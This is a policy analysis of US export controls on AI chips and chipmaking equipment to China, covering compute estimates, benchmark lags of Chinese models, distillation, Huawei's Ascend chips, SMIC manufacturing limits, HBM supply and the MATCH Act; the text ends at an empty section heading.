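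If the controls are working, Chinese companies should have less compute than they would otherwise. Their best models should trail American ones, their developers should report shortages, and some models should be late or smaller than planned. All of these things have happened to some degree, though each could have other causes.

### How large is the compute gap?

Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

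The gap is wider when measured by chip ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's total at just over 5% at the end of 2025, and falling. Epoch AI estimated sales of each kind of chip, then divided them among buyers using company accounts and analysts' estimates. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total, which implies roughly one million for all Chinese companies combined. That excludes smuggled chips, which would add about 660,000 by Epoch AI's central estimate, and chips rented abroad.

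ChinaTalk estimates that China's AI industry has access to computing power equivalent to about 2.8 million H100 chips. One writer added up the supply of chips, including rented ones, while another estimated how much compute the industry needs. They compared results only at the end. The agreement is encouraging, though the second writer concedes that both estimates could be wrong and match by coincidence.

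China's chips are also in smaller clusters. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips, or 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

It is less clear how much of the gap comes from the controls. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, so they would have bought fewer chips even without the controls. But their revenue is low partly because they lack chips to serve customers. In *AI and the American Dream* (2026), Feith, a former US official who favors tighter controls, cites the effort Chinese firms and brokers put into smuggling as a sign that the controls are limiting their supply. He is surely right that companies wouldn't go to that trouble if they could get enough chips legally. But he also notes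 that China had received no H200s as of April 2026, and that this may reflect Beijing's resistance as much as American rules.

### How many months behind are Chinese models?

The usual way to measure the lag is to find the first American model that was as good as a given Chinese one and count the months between the two releases, but it is hard to decide whether one model is as good as another.

CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrows a method from school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

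1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates models' ability and tasks' difficulty on the same scale, on which a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. It chooses the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. By this method, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about as able in April 2026 as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier.

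Epoch AI uses a similar method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis instead averages benchmark scores using weights it has chosen. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a blogger's analysis, calculates the lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3 using both methods. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

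| Chinese model | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---:|
| Best available, since 2023 | Epoch AI's index | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI, all fields | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, all fields | 6 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, cybersecurity | 4 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch AI's index, calculated by scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, calculated by scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

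The choice of tests explains much of the spread. On the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its own report, V4 looked only about two months behind. It did much worse on tests that CAISI keeps private, passing 44% of one set of programming tasks compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern for open-weight models in general, with a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 on public ones. Developers can train for public tests, so the private results are probably more accurate. CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the answer, but it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results.

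Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage instead. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 10 to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. These figures are hard to interpret because the percentage depends on how difficult the test is. V4's score of 90% on a set of graduate-level science questions was close to GPT-5.5's 96%, but across all of CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4's.

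The lag has also varied over time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb) measures open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index and finds a lag of nearly 10 months for DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024. The lag shrank sharply a month later, when DeepSeek released R1. Chinese progress seems to have stalled in the second half of 2025. On Epoch AI's index, an Alibaba model from July scored 145.3 and DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6 in December, while the best American score rose from about 147 to 154. The run of strong releases in the table followed. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro came within three points of the best American model on the Artificial Analysis index, according to the ETNews article *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026). A month later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models could fall up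 to nine months behind.

Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that denying China compute isn't working, because the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington kept tightening the controls. Graylin spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China. His estimate of two or three months is at the low end, but the lag did shrink in 2026 on nearly every measure. That is decent evidence against the claim that controls would make China fall steadily further behind, but weaker evidence that they had no effect, because the gap might have closed completely without them.

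Public releases may also make the gap look smaller than it is. scaling01 suspects that American developers were holding back their strongest models in July, and Axios reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had models far more powerful than any they had released. scaling01 also estimates that American companies' longer safety testing makes the gap look about a month smaller.

### What do Chinese developers say?

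Some Chinese AI developers have said they are short of advanced chips or computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips. In November 2025, Moonshot's staff said in an online Q&A with users that they trained on H800s and had fewer and weaker chips than American developers. The next month, DeepSeek wrote in its technical report on V3.2 that the model knew less about the world than the best closed models because it had been trained with less compute.

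In January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. He said OpenAI could devote a huge amount of compute to research, while his own team used most of its compute to meet customers' demands. At the same event, Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, said the gap might be widening. Zhipu limited new subscriptions to its coding service that month because it was short of compute.

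Zhipu turned customers away soon after listing its shares in Hong Kong, which suggests that its chip shortage was real, because a newly listed company is unlikely to give up revenue just to make a political point. Still, executives who want access to better chips have a reason to complain about shortages, and a shortage can also serve as an excuse for a mediocre model.

The best-documented delay is DeepSeek's. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei chips, that the training failed even with Huawei's engineers on site, and that the company went back to Nvidia chips. DeepSeek kept improving V3 in the meantime, but didn't release V4 until 16 months after V3. Beijing's desire for independence from American chips caused at least part of the delay, and the controls had made that desire more urgent.

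Training on Chinese chips has gone better since. Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator entirely on Huawei hardware. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a much bigger claim from the delivery company Meituan, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. That many chips would plausibly be enough. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, a model of about the same size, took an estimated 4.2 × 10^24 operations to train. If each chip had a third of an H100's speed and ran at 20% of that, the training would take about 15 days.

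Software is probably the bigger obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep training on Western chips when they can get them. Adding chips doesn't help much if training runs crash every few hours or produce subtly wrong results.

### What does a large training run need?

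BIS once set its threshold for controlling models at 10^26 training operations. Completing a training run of that size in 90 days would take about 32,500 H100s, with each running at 40% of its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. The H20 is less than a sixth as fast, so the same run would take about 217,000 of them.

The table applies the same assumptions to some real models, using Epoch AI's estimates of how many operations it took to train them. The figures for Qwen3-Max and Grok 4 are speculative.

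| Training run | Operations | H100s for 90 days | H20s for 90 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 7,400 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-Max (2025) | 1.5 × 10^25 | 4,900 | 33,000 |
| The 10^26 example | 1.0 × 10^26 | 32,500 | 217,000 |
| xAI Grok 4 (2025) | 5.0 × 10^26 | 163,000 | 1,090,000 |

The estimates in the H20 column are optimistic because synchronizing 217,000 chips is harder than synchronizing 32,500, and one failed chip can delay the rest.

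China has enough chips for the run. Even if it has only 1.7 million H100-equivalents, the run would need about 2% of them, or 32,500. The chips at Horinger could finish it in 36 days if they ran as efficiently as H100s, though Colossus 2 would need less than three days. Yet the main Chinese models of 2025 each took around 4 × 10^24 operations to train, about a fifth of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

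So the total doesn't stop a Chinese company from training a large model, but many companies share it, and each has other uses for its chips. Compute is spread among many users elsewhere too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers in the world had less than half of global compute at the end of 2025. But a Chinese developer that gathers 32,500 good chips for three months gives up much more of its other work than Google would.

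### Did scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many people concluded that the controls had failed or even backfired. R1 performed almost as well as OpenAI's best public model, and it was built on V3, whose final training run cost $5.6 million by DeepSeek's estimate. Investors wondered whether AI still needed so many expensive chips, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day.

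Some of DeepSeek's methods were clearly responses to weak hardware. DeepSeek's engineers made up for the H800's slower links by writing software that sent data between chips while the chips were still calculating. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to multiply and take up less memory.

The largest saving came from the design of the model. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training takes about six operations for every parameter in use and every token of text, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens:

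6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

The model used only one-eighteenth of its parameters at a time. Google and others had used this design, called a mixture of experts, well before the controls.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after October 2022 Chinese research shifted, relative to American research, toward compressing models and running them cheaply. Chinese programmers also began making more copies of public language-model code to work on around the dates of major US measures, and the increase was about 12 times as large as among Americans. Both results fit with scarcity redirecting effort, but OpenAI released ChatGPT seven weeks after the October 2022 controls, and Chinese companies with tight budgets would have wanted cheaper models anyway. The paper presents the link to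 the controls as an association.

R1 is weaker evidence against the controls than it first seemed. DeepSeek trained on H800s, which Nvidia sold legally until October 2023, so its success owes much to a gap in the 2022 rule. The $5.6 million training figure also excludes the cost of buying the chips, paying staff and running earlier experiments.

Epoch AI's figures show that good methods can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a capable model. xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, took about 88 times as many operations to train as R1 and scored slightly lower on the index. This is partly because R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which makes up for some training but takes more compute every time someone uses the model. But American developers can be just as efficient. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, took about as much compute to train as R1 and scored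 about the same.

Better methods and more chips multiply each other. If a method triples what each chip can do, a company with seven times the chips keeps its sevenfold advantage by using the same method, which it can learn from DeepSeek's published papers. Efficiency makes the controls less useful only if models reach a level of ability beyond which extra compute adds little. That level probably exists for many business uses, but it may not for finding software vulnerabilities before an opponent does.

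### How much did they learn from American models?

Distillation could also have narrowed the gap. A developer can train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, or use the stronger model to grade the weaker one's work. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters. Distillation is common in the industry and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

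Informed people disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Feith calls it mass theft of intellectual property. Graylin replies that nearly all developers distill one another's models and that about half the world's AI researchers come from China, so copying is unlikely to explain most of China's progress.

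The reported volumes suggest that distillation has played a limited role. Anthropic, which competes with these companies, said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had conducted about 16 million exchanges with its models through fake accounts. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. Distillation on this scale can't replace basic training, which takes most of the computing operations. It can help a lot afterward, when developers teach a model to reason and use tools, because a fairly small number of good examples can make a large difference at that stage.

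scaling01 looked for signs of it in the index scores and found that Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, despite having less compute. Distillation would explain that. So would the fact that it is easier to follow than to lead, or a focus on the skills that public tests measure. Kimi K3's uneven results are more suggestive. It beat every American model at designing web pages, but in the July tests by the British and American governments it got through only 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated network attack on average, while the best American models got through 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. American companies block many requests for attack code, so there would be fewer such answers to copy.

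If Chinese models have stayed close to American ones mainly through distillation, the chip controls have held China back more than the lag suggests, and American companies are giving away some of the benefit through their own services. Selling China more chips would then be a mistake, since its developers could combine the copied answers with more compute of their own. Blocking distillation would widen the gap without any new chip rule, but it is difficult when a company can open thousands of accounts under false names.

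### What is a chip worth if methods keep improving?

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were then the best in the world. 32,500 H100s can perform that many operations in three months, so a rule meant to keep China from ever gathering enough chips for one such training run has little chance of working.

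Chips can still determine how soon a country gets there. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability about sixfold each year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year. If a developer benefits from both trends, it can do about 15 times as much each year as the year before. A developer with less compute than the leader then reaches the leader's present level after

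log(compute ratio) / log(15) years.

Each halving of compute adds roughly three months to the lag. The lag is three months with half the compute, five months with a third, and about nine months with a seventh.

This crude model assumes that Chinese developers learn of new methods as soon as American ones do, that their compute grows as fast, and that they devote the same share of it to their largest runs. Even so, its estimate of nine months is close to the four to eight months that the better measures show, and distillation could explain the difference.

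The model also gives a rough estimate of the controls' effect, a delay of about four months if Chinese companies would otherwise have had a third as much compute as American ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers the sale of three million H200s to China by the United States in 2026. By ChinaTalk's count, those chips would roughly double China's compute, so they might shorten the lag by about three months.

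Whether three months is worth the lost sales depends on what happens in that time. Companies would have substantial time to repair vulnerabilities that a new model has found, but an army may take more than a year to approve a model for use.

### Serving users and running experiments

The shortage probably hurts Chinese companies more in serving users than in training. A popular service needs chips every day, long after training ends, and it needs more of them as better models attract customers. Agents, which work through long tasks with little supervision, add to the demand. If 100 million people each use 10,000 tokens a day on a model that, like V3, uses 37 billion parameters at a time, serving them takes about 9,000 H100s running at 10% of full speed. If one million programmers each run agents that process 10 million tokens a day, serving them takes about 87,000.

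This is consistent with Zhipu's rationing and Lin's complaint that customers were taking most of the compute. It also suggests that the H20, which ran models respectably, helped Chinese AI more than its training speed implied.

Chinese developers can partly get around the chip shortage by publishing their models' weights, because foreign users can then run the models on their own chips. CAISI tested V4 on H200s and B200s. It found V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, based on the developers' own prices. A shortage of chips in China therefore limits what Chinese companies can earn from their models much more than how widely people use them.

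The effect on experiments is the hardest to see and may be the most important. Researchers try new methods on small models before a large run, so a team with fewer chips tests fewer ideas. Kaplan gives algorithms a lot of weight but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. (Anthropic has long supported chip controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors.) If he is right, better algorithms depend partly on compute, and the model above understates the harm from losing chips. That harm would appear gradually, as Chinese researchers found some ideas late and never got to test others.

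The remote access rule may provide the best test so far of whether the controls slow Chinese AI, once it applies to existing rentals in February 2027. If BIS refuses most of the licenses, some Chinese developers will lose access to tens of thousands of good chips within a few months, while smaller developers that never rented abroad will lose none. If the large renters' models then fall behind and the smaller developers' models don't, it will be much harder to attribute the difference to talent or distillation.

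## Have the controls strengthened China's own chip industry?

Some companies that sell to China argue that the controls are building up their future competitors. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, says cutting China off would speed up China's development of its own tools, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). Nvidia has made a similar argument about chips. Both companies have money at stake, and China provides about a fifth of ASML's sales.

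The redirection claim, as applied to chips, is that Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead, and that this makes Huawei a serious rival sooner than if Nvidia had kept the market. Huawei would spend the revenue on its next chip, and its new customers would find the faults in its software.

### What would show it?

Growth at Chinese chipmakers doesn't by itself show that the controls helped them, because Beijing was already funding the industry. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and included semiconductors in its Made in China 2025 plan a year later. Huawei released CANN, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software, in 2018. Feith, who favors tighter controls, notes that China also succeeded in solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and drones without comparable American restrictions. That is a good reason not to credit the controls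 with everything Chinese chipmakers have done since 2022, though it also suggests that Beijing is often good at building industries.

State money had done less to persuade private companies to buy Chinese chips. Alibaba, for example, had little commercial reason to buy a slower chip with worse software while it could get Nvidia's. If the controls redirected this demand to Chinese chipmakers, purchases of Chinese chips should have jumped, and China should then have produced more or better chips than it would have with subsidies alone.

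Customers in China received about 4 million AI cards in 2025, according to IDC, a research firm cited in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). Nvidia supplied 55% of them and Chinese companies 41%. Huawei shipped about 812,000, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head 265,000, and Baidu's Kunlunxin and the chip designer Cambricon about 116,000 each. Forecasts of the Chinese share in 2026 range from about half, which the research firm TrendForce predicted in December 2025, to around 90%, in Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA and AMD Could Fall to 10% of China AI Chip Market*.

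The GPU maker Moore Threads had revenue of 1.74 billion yuan ($257 million) in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). The controls surely helped, but they don't explain all of that revenue, since many local governments building computing centers had implicit orders to buy Chinese chips.

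It is much harder to show that these sales have led to extra chips.

### How good are Chinese chips?

Huawei's main AI chip of 2026 is the Ascend 950, which comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR has slower memory and is meant for reading prompts. The 950DT, planned for the last quarter of the year, has faster memory for producing answers. The Ascend and B300 figures below come from Epoch AI, with speeds converted to TPP.

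| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 8,000 |

The 950 does arithmetic about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and less than a sixth as fast as the B300. Tom's Hardware places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200. That seems inconsistent with these figures, because the two Nvidia chips do arithmetic at the same speed and each has more than twice the 950PR's memory bandwidth.

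Huawei looks better on price. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's chip does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. A 950DT could therefore be decent value for running models. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's racks, but draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable systems. Training models is harder, and Tom's Hardware reports that China had to roll back demands that companies train on domestic chips.

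By one measure, Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is less powerful than the older 910C. Epoch AI's totals imply that the 910C is equivalent to about 0.8 of an H100 on paper and the 950 to about 0.5. (DeepSeek's researchers put the 910C at 60% of an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.) The 910C had two processor dies of about 665 square millimeters each, and TSMC reportedly made many of them. The 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimeters each, and Huawei depends much more on SMIC, China's leading foundry, to make them. The 950 does have the advantage of calculating directly with the 8-bit numbers that make models cheaper to run.

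Huawei plans to double its chips' performance with each of the next two generations. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to the B200 that Nvidia introduced in late 2024. But Nvidia is improving its chips faster, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage on paper to grow from about 7-fold to 17.5-fold in 2027.

### How many can China make?

DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* estimates the output of all Chinese suppliers of high-end chips for cloud data centers. 3DTested reports JP Morgan's estimates of Cambricon's output.

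| Source | Year | What it counts | Chips |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| IDC | 2025 | All Chinese suppliers | 1.65 million |
| IDC | 2025 | Huawei | 812,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | Huawei | 800,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Huawei | 1.5 million |
| DIGITIMES | 2026 | High-end cloud chips, all Chinese suppliers | 2.12 million |
| JP Morgan | 2026 | Cambricon | 300,000–350,000 |

The totals don't all measure the same thing. DIGITIMES expects growth of 136%, which implies about 900,000 chips in 2025, little more than half of IDC's count. Plans have also slipped. In 2025, Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, but Epoch AI now expects about 430,000.

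Because Huawei's chips are weak, its gap with Nvidia is far wider in compute than in units. Epoch AI equates Huawei's 1.5 million chips with 880,000 H100s, and the 5.9 million chips it expects from Nvidia with 23 million H100s. On those figures, Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia. Feith cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will produce 1 to 2% as much compute as the United States.

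Still, Huawei is on course to nearly double its output in a year. Whether the controls caused this growth depends on whether its output had been limited by a lack of customers or of parts.

### Manufacturing without the best machines

Since 2019, the United States has worked with the Netherlands to keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines out of China. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a longer wavelength. To print the finest patterns, SMIC has to expose the same layer several times with slightly different designs, which takes longer and creates more chances for error.

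SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter. The TSMC process for Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead through 2030.

SMIC also has to throw away more of what it makes. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is

yield = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square millimeter and A is the die's area. Epoch AI uses a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimeters as an example. If 70% of those work, D is about 0.0026. At the same defect rate, about 35% of 400-millimeter dies would work but only 18% of 665-millimeter ones. The smaller dies would therefore give Huawei about 3.3 times as many good dies from the same silicon, which probably explains why it accepted a weaker chip. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, and chipmakers can often rescue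 a faulty die by switching off the broken part, so the real figures may be better.

Even at that yield, SMIC seems to have enough capacity for Huawei's AI chips. A standard wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 square millimeters, of which about 50 would work. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950 chips in 2026. Each uses two dies, so they would take about 3,600 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and would no longer be the bottleneck for Ascend chips. But SMIC also needs some of that capacity for phone chips and other chip designers. Production is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that it takes six months to get from starting a wafer to finished chips, plus two months for packaging.

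Huawei also used foreign silicon. In 2024, it evaded the controls by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through Sophgo. A teardown of a 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, revealed TSMC dies and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. So part of the growth that looks like China's response to the controls came from Huawei's evasion of them.

### The memory shortage

HBM limits Huawei more than SMIC does. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of it in late 2024, before the American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. It divides Huawei's 1.5 million chips for the year by the memory they use:

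- 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can make in quantity.
- 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier.
- 240,000 use HBM from the Chinese manufacturers CXMT and XMC.
- 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM.

Even the 240,000 may be too many. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping some without naming the source.

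In September, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters and admitted that supply couldn't keep up (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). In early December, it showed prospective customers the Ascend 960DT and asked them to supply their own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which suggests that it does not lack customers (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*).

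This weakens the redirection claim for now. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, and memory supply determines how many it makes, another customer turned away by Nvidia doesn't increase Huawei's output this year. The extra demand can still raise Huawei's prices and profits, and it gives CXMT a good reason to build more HBM lines. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis figures in which CXMT's HBM production grows from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Any effect of redirected demand on chip output would show up in those later years.

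### Why controls on tools work differently

A control on finished chips sends Chinese buyers to Chinese sellers. A control on HBM or chipmaking equipment limits what those sellers can make.

The United States banned sales to China of both AI chips and the EUV machines and Korean memory used to make them, so Huawei has customers it can't supply. If Washington had banned only the chips in 2022, Huawei would have gained many of Nvidia's customers along with the means to supply them, and the redirection claim would probably have been right. A ban on only the machines and memory would have left Huawei with trouble making chips and fewer buyers for them.

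Feith thinks chipmaking equipment may be the most important target, because a finished chip gives China compute today while a machine lets it make chips for years. Chip controls also take effect faster than equipment controls. A company that can't buy chips notices within months, but a foundry that can't buy new machines can keep using its old ones. The controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are only now starting to hurt because companies that saw them coming could stockpile the memory beforehand.

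Controls on equipment can also redirect demand to Chinese toolmakers. A foundry that can't buy an American etching machine may buy one from Naura instead. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* judges that Chinese machines for etching and for depositing thin layers are at or near the standard that advanced chips require, though they may be slower and in short supply. But Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

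The controls have also changed what Huawei works on. Since SMIC can't make transistors much smaller, Huawei is learning to stack two layers of processor circuitry, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Huawei reports that a phone chip built this way in 2026 has 54% more transistors per square millimeter and uses 41% less power. The export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers. Besi, a leading supplier of these machines, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half.

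Stacking large AI chips will be much harder than stacking phone chips, because both dies in a stack must work and larger dies are more likely to have defects. At the defect rate in the earlier example, about half of all stacked phone chips would work, but only 1 or 2% of stacks made from 800-square-millimeter dies would. Huawei doesn't plan a stacked Ascend until 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack its own chips, which will have denser circuitry.

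### The MATCH Act

American toolmakers aren't allowed to maintain machines in China's advanced chip factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can. Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close gaps like this one. Senator Ricketts's office (2026) describes its targets as "chokepoint" machines that adversaries can't make themselves. Limiting the ban to such machines is sensible, because a ban on tools that China can nearly make would mostly hand sales to Chinese companies like Naura. A House committee moved the bill partway toward that limit when, according to Tom's Hardware, it dropped a blanket ban on one type of etching machine but kept the ban on advanced DUV lithography.

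The original bill also singled out every factory run by CXMT, Huawei, SMIC and two other Chinese chipmakers, according to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Representative Baumgartner's office.

On December 8, 2026, a version of the act appeared in both the House and Senate drafts of the annual defense bill. Stan (2026), in *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*, sets out its main terms:

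- Allies have 150 days to match American controls on advanced chipmaking equipment. After that, the United States applies its own rules to their companies' machines.
- Companies need a license to service equipment at Chinese chip factories.
- Factories in China with non-Chinese owners are exempt.
- The rules expire after five years.

*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former White House official, as saying that this version was softer than the original but would still stop China from getting several critical tools it can now buy. He also said the defense bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

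The servicing rule might do the most damage, but nobody knows how much. Lithography and etching machines need constant adjustment and new parts, and ChinaTalk mentions experts who think China's machines would stop working within a year without servicing. It doubts this, because most of the engineers who look after the machines are Chinese and could go to work for the chip factories. Parts are a bigger problem, because DUV machines wear out their lasers, and replacements usually come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Japan's Gigaphoton. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to supply them instead. If it couldn't, SMIC would gradually lose the machines it depends on most.

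The Netherlands earns a lot from ASML's sales to China, and its government objects to Washington deciding what Dutch companies may export. It sent its trade minister to Washington on December 9 to lobby against the bill. The EU's trade commissioner also wants allies to agree on controls rather than have one country impose them, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The United States tried to impose its own controls in 1982, when President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan gave in a few months later. ChinaTalk considers the comparison weak, since Washington has been negotiating over chip tools for years and the Europeans saw the pipeline as vital to their energy supply.

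### What do studies of companies show?

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, compares American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under US export controls with suppliers whose customers did not. The affected suppliers' shares fell about 2.5% relative to the market after the controls were announced, a combined loss of about $130 billion. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell.

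The suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the controls didn't cover, but the study found no sign that they replaced those customers with others in the United States or allied countries. This matters for the redirection claim because lost sales can mean less money for American research. That concern applies poorly to Nvidia, whose sales elsewhere have grown so fast that it can hardly be short of research money.

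*Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) measures how far the two countries' technologies had separated by how often Chinese and American patents in the same field cite each other. It reports that fields with more separation had more Chinese patents, but that Chinese companies in those fields had lower productivity and market value. That is roughly what one would expect if Chinese engineers were spending their time reinventing things they could once buy. But these findings are associations, and Beijing's subsidies may have encouraged both the separation and the patents.

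Neither study can settle the question for AI chips. The October 2022 rules covered all of China, so there are no unaffected Chinese chip buyers to compare against. Studies of listed companies have a selection problem, because the US government tends to list companies that are already doing well. If Huawei's patents increased after its listing, they might have increased anyway. Patent counts are also a poor measure of whether a chip works.

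### Soviet computers and American satellites

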